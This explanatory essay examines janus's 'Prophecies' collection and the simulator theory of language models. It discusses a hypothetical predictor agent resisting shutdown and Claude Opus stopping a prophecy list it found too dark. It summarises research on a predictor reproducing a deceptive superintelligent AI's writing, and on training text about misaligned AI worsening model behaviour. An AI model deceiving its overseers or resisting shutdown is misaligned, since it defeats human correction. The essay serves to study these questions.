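Even if the predictions in "Talking To Eliza" clearly came true, that wouldn't show that the model had made them independently. Good's paper, which *Prophecies* quotes under 1963, also introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. The excerpt leaves that part out, but a model that recognised the source could easily have continued the idea.

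The same problem affects the page's largest apparent success, the idea that learning to predict text could lead to general intelligence. In a passage dated 2026 and credited to Luke Muehlhauser, AI design has become a matter of collecting enough data and letting a large network find the structure in it, which sounds a lot like what happened. But Alexander and Gao had already argued for the idea in 2019 and 2020. If janus's prompt included their entries, as the order of the page suggests, the model could have copied the idea from them.

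Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. A passage supports an idea to the extent that it was more likely to appear if the idea is true than if it is false:

P(passage | idea true, prompt) / P(passage | idea false, prompt)

A prompt full of people arguing for an idea makes a passage repeating it likely whether the idea is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the passage barely changes the odds. The model's training text may have contained good evidence for the idea, but then the support comes from that evidence, and Alexander's argument can be judged without the generated version. Counting both would count the same evidence twice.

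A more interesting candidate for a successful prediction appears in "Talking To Eliza", where the AI explains that the most common way to develop an AI is to give it "educational material designed by other AIs". By 2024, developers were training models on a good deal of machine-written text. Karpathy's entry for 2022 makes a similar prediction, that language models will have partly machine-generated textbooks. The page doesn't record whether janus added that entry before or after generating the passage. If the entry was in the prompt, the model was repeating him. If janus added it afterwards, the model made the prediction first, and this would be one of the best guesses on the page.

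In the experiment with Claude Opus, the model described a future of merging minds, simulated worlds and an AI called Wintermute, a name taken from the Gibson excerpt in the prompt. One commenter on *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism* said that reading the result as prediction would be a mistake, and that it would have given more new ideas to someone who had read less of the material behind it.

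Claude Opus also credited one passage to a "Mu-Koan", though the quotations it received stopped at 2022 and Mu doesn't appear in *Prophecies* until 2025. "Mu" is a famous answer in Zen Buddhism, roughly a refusal of the question, and a koan is a Zen riddle, so a model writing mystical prose could easily pair them. Claude Opus's training text may also have included *Prophecies* or other people's discussions of it, so the overlap doesn't show that two models independently discovered the same being.

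## What did Prophecies contribute to the simulator view of language models?

*Prophecies* shows the experience behind the theory of language models that janus set out in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, but it adds no argument for the theory. janus says in the essay that the word "simulator" came to mind after many hours of generating text with GPT-3, much of it open-ended and some of it hundreds of pages long, and *Prophecies* is that kind of text. The collection and the essay also share four quotations. They quote the French theorist Jean Baudrillard on a reality produced from "memory banks and command models", the LessWrong users Gurkenglas and Aiyen on GPT-2 and AGI, and Blake Lemoine on Google's chatbot system LaMDA. The theory and the collection clearly came out of the same reading, though it is hard to tell which came first.

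### One model, many characters

janus's thesis is that a base model and the characters in its output are different things. The model is a simulator and the characters are simulacra. janus compares the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that physics hasn't mastered the course, although the student's pen moved according to physical law. The same laws moved the pen of the student who passed.

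A wrong answer from GPT-3 may likewise reflect the prompt more than the model. In Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, Scott Alexander retells how a user asked a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model had continued the first prompt as an ordinary text about the question.

The main reason for separating model and character is the way a base model learns. For each word of its training text, the model's loss, or penalty, is −log q(w), where q(w) is the probability it gave to the word w that actually came next. If the words that could follow a passage have true frequencies p(w), the average loss is

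−Σ p(w) log q(w)

which is smallest when q equals p. Training therefore pushes the model towards the right probabilities for whatever people write, including their lies, mistakes and failed plans. It doesn't reward the model for anything its own text brings about, because the model only predicts other people's text during training.

janus used this to argue against a tempting alternative, that GPT is an actor who wants to play its parts well. An agent that valued accurate prediction might steer conversations towards easily predicted text, or resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Nothing in the training rewards either behaviour, so janus saw no need to suppose that there was an actor behind the roles. The argument assumes that the model ends up doing what its training rewards and doesn't pick up some other aim along the way, as janus acknowledges.

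From this, janus derived the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. For example, a model that writes a villain need not share his goals, and will just as readily write his downfall, because stories about overconfident villains tend to end that way.

The narrators in *some quotes are apocryphal*, an archived copy of *Prophecies*, have conflicting attitudes toward AI. In a 2026 diary entry, Jack Smith says that he used to be afraid of deep learning and no longer is. In "Anti-Epistles", under 2024, the narrator is losing an argument with a "demon text" that answers questions he hasn't asked yet. The narrator who admires Mu's poetry also wants to kill Mu before it gets smarter. If the model itself held all these attitudes, it would have to welcome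 AI, dread it and be planning to destroy it. The simulator view attributes them to the simulacra instead, so they don't have to be consistent.

A human novelist could also write all three narrators, so their variety fits the actor theory equally well. Only the argument about training counts against that theory.

Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, came close to janus's distinction. janus quotes him as saying that LaMDA is not a chatbot but "a system for generating chatbots". He then describes it as a sort of hive mind of all the chatbots it can create, and says that with practice one can reach personas with deep knowledge of its "core intelligence". *Prophecies* includes the sentence about these personas, while *Simulators* ends the quotation just before it and presents Lemoine as confused about what LaMDA is. For janus, a persona that claims to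 know the mind at the core is another simulacrum, and its testimony is no more reliable than that of a persona that claims to be a paperclip.

### How characters come to suspect that they are simulated

Many simulacra notice that something is wrong with their world. Alexander explains how this happens in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, using a story set in Victorian times in which a character takes out her cell phone.

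The phone is a mistake, but it is now part of the prompt and nothing marks it as a mistake. The model continues the text as if a person had written all of it, so it needs to predict what sort of story would have both Victorians and phones in it. A dream or a simulation would explain the combination, so the characters begin to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether it is real. Their discussion also becomes part of the prompt, which makes further discussion of this kind likely.

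This effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of stories with this opening are ordinary historical fiction and 1 percent involve dreams or simulations. A phone appears in one in 100,000 of the ordinary stories and in one in 100 of the others. Once a phone has appeared, the odds that the story involves a dream or simulation are 0.01 × 0.01 to 0.99 × 0.00001, which is a probability of about 91 percent.

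janus's Harry Potter pastiche goes further. Professor Quirrell teaches Harry about "Variant Extrusion", a kind of magic that makes a book hold a whole collection of possible stories at once, and about spirits who are self-aware only on the book's pages. A slide in the lesson begins to type itself. Harry guesses that the paper is creating a universe while he reads it, and Quirrell seems pleased. This is a fair description of a language model running in the Loom, but Alexander calls it a "rigged demo". janus spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts of that.

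GPT-3 sometimes identified its output correctly with less help. When it got stuck repeating a sentence, it might break the loop by writing that the text was an example of a language model's output. Its training text included discussions of GPT-2, many with samples in which GPT-2 repeated itself, so a loop was a good clue that the document was about language models. While generating documentation for the Loom, GPT-3 once wrote "and" over and over, then introduced the text as an essay on how to use GPT-2. It named the wrong model; it had recognised a type of document, as a well-read person could have from the same lines.

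A character's correct suspicion is therefore not by itself evidence that the model is self-aware. Better evidence would be an accurate claim about the model's own workings that could not have come from the prompt, the training text or the person choosing completions. *Prophecies* can't supply this, because janus chose the completions and the early quotations include many texts written as if they knew they were texts. In a 2019 quotation by the writer ctrlcreep, the narrator is a sentence that gets caught repeating a single line and then refuses, saying "I cannot copy these words". With quotations like this in the prompt, the creatures in "Pronoia Monolith" who know they exist only in dreams are an ordinary continuation.

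In the last Mu scene, the narrator asks who is writing the story and addresses something called "Transformer", the name of the kind of neural network GPT uses. This is less impressive than it looks, because people had been writing about transformers since 2017 and the prompt had already established that the subject was AI.

### The dispute over the word

Some critics accept that models produce many characters but think "simulator" is a misleading name. A reviewer on LessWrong called the essay's core thesis wrong, arguing that predicting a text can be a very different task from producing it. The reviewer's best example is a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. If a web page gives a hash followed by the original text, whoever made the page already had the text and only had to paste the hash above it. A model reading from the top would have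 to break the code to predict the text, and imitating that person's thoughts would not help.

The reviewer had also seen people draw bad conclusions from the essay. Some thought language models could never outperform humans, since they only simulate them. Others thought making models larger was safe because it would only make the simulation more faithful. janus is not responsible for the first conclusion, having argued in *Simulators* that a predictor can surpass everyone it learned from.

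Defenders of the essay replied that it makes almost no claim about what happens inside the network. On their reading, the text so far is the state of a small world, the model is the rule that adds the next word, and the simulation is a program applying this rule repeatedly. The reviewer objected that nearly any step-by-step system would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games. One defender answered that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, would not continue like Carlsen, because it was trained to win and not to imitate anyone.

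The defenders' reading is better, but it reduces "GPT is a simulator" to little more than "GPT predicts the next word, and people can run it repeatedly". The theory is still a useful way to think about prompts, because it leads people to consider what document would contain the text they want, which is how janus built *Prophecies*.

### What assistant training changed

*Simulators* mostly describes base models, while most people now use assistants. To make an assistant, a company prompts a base model to play a helpful chatbot, then rewards and punishes its responses until that character becomes the default. janus left the effect of such training as a question for later work, and has since focused mainly on the personalities of chat models.

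Alexander reports that an older version of GPT-3, asked for a random number, gave varied answers and failed in varied ways. InstructGPT, a version trained with human feedback, almost always answered 63, and it settled on another number when the request was reworded. Nobody had trained it to do this. In another project, OpenAI rewarded GPT-3 for cheerful text, and the model ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt was. In one case, it inserted a section break and started a new chapter at a wedding.

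A pure predictor would have no reason to shift a text to a wedding halfway through, since few documents do that. Reward training had produced a tendency that stayed the same from prompt to prompt, and a stable assistant persona is a much more elaborate version of such a tendency. The simulator view doesn't explain why this persona keeps coming back, though one can still call the assistant a simulacrum.

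In *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism*, Jessica Taylor's experiment with Claude Opus shows both the assistant and the characters it simulated. She kept telling Claude to extend the list of prophecies, and the future they described went from merging minds to intelligences spread across galaxies and infected by a worm made of pure information. Several speakers urged everyone to dissolve into the Void. Eventually Claude refused to continue, apparently because the prophecies had become too dark. A base model might have written a prophet who fell silent, but it would have been unlikely to stop the list and object to it.

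Taylor commented on the passages as she would on the work of a human futurist. She thought it realistic that people would hand over more and more decisions to AI. The worm seemed unlikely to her, because minds that travel between galaxies would have had time to fix their philosophical weaknesses on the way. She also complained that the metaphysics wasn't weird enough, because people already had the ideas of oneness, ego death and the void.

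When a commenter said that treating this as forecasting would be a mistake, Taylor replied that the ideas need not be good futurism, since criticising and correcting them can lead to it. That is true, but the critic then deserves most of the credit. Her argument about the worm relies on the speed of light, which she brought up herself, and a bad human forecast could have prompted the same thought.

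The experiment was also a single run with nothing to compare it to, so it can't show which themes came from *Prophecies*, and many may have come from Claude. In Taylor's earlier post, *Is Claude a mystic?*, a game called "Banana Quest" drifted into talk of the fabric of reality and a cosmic dance. Taylor cites *Prophecies* there as an example of the same tendency, but asks how much prompting and selection contribute to such outputs and concedes that the evidence so far is "not especially convincing".

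Later Claude models drift in this direction too. According to one of the people interviewed in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, this happens by default when the models talk to each other and nobody steers the conversation. The interviewer mentions Alexander's explanation that a slight inclination grows as two copies of the model reflect it back to each other. A growing list of quotations could have a similar effect on a single model. Anthropic has released several newer versions of Claude Opus to replace the one Taylor used, so her run is weak evidence about current models.

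Other readers have responded to *Prophecies* mainly as literature. *commentary on the turing apocrypha*, which seems to be written in a language model's own voice, finds the line "don't worry everyone becomes me" chilling because it suggests the loss of boundaries between minds rather than death. When a LessWrong user asked Claude Opus 4 for another entry, it wrote a file warning readers that its words could see them. The user called the ideas in such passages stock phrases, perhaps half of them invented by GPT. If so, models have developed their own genre, and a model that writes in it is following conventions rather than reporting an experience.

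### Writing as a future AI

*Prophecies* also contains a harmless case of a language model imitating an AI, a problem that worries safety researchers. In his diary, Jack Smith quotes an essay on ethics, supposedly written by an AI in February 2026, and declares that no human could have written it. The future date and the earlier quotations had made an AI a plausible author, so the model imitated one.

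Researchers have considered using a much stronger predictor to generate useful text from the future, such as a paper that explains how to make powerful AI safe. janus raised the idea in *Simulators* but doubted that it would work well, because writing out a finished paper from beginning to end is a poor way to solve a hard problem. Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a more serious danger in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A good predictor must account for the possibility that a superintelligent AI will have written some of the future's text. If that AI is deceptive, an accurate prediction of its writing will be deceptive too.

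A later date makes it more likely that such an AI exists. Asking for something that people probably couldn't write on their own makes an AI author more likely still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is twenty times as likely as a person to write a brilliant safety paper. If the predictor initially assigns a 1 percent probability to an AI author, the paper's brilliance raises it to about 17 percent. If the initial probability is 10 percent because the date is later, it rises to about 69 percent.

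Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless someone finds a way around this, the method is safe only in worlds that would have been safe without it. If dangerous AIs are unlikely in the future, the predictor will rarely imitate them, but its help is also less needed. The argument doesn't depend on *Prophecies*. The AIs on that page pose no such threat, because the model that generated them could not have reproduced the reasoning of a system far smarter than itself, and its training data described AIs mainly through fiction and speculation.

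Text about AI can also affect models by becoming part of their training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra machine-written documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This suggests that part of the simulator view still applies to assistants, since text about AIs in a model's training data continues to influence how it behaves as an AI. The experiment varied whole collections of documents, so it provides no evidence about *Prophecies* itself.
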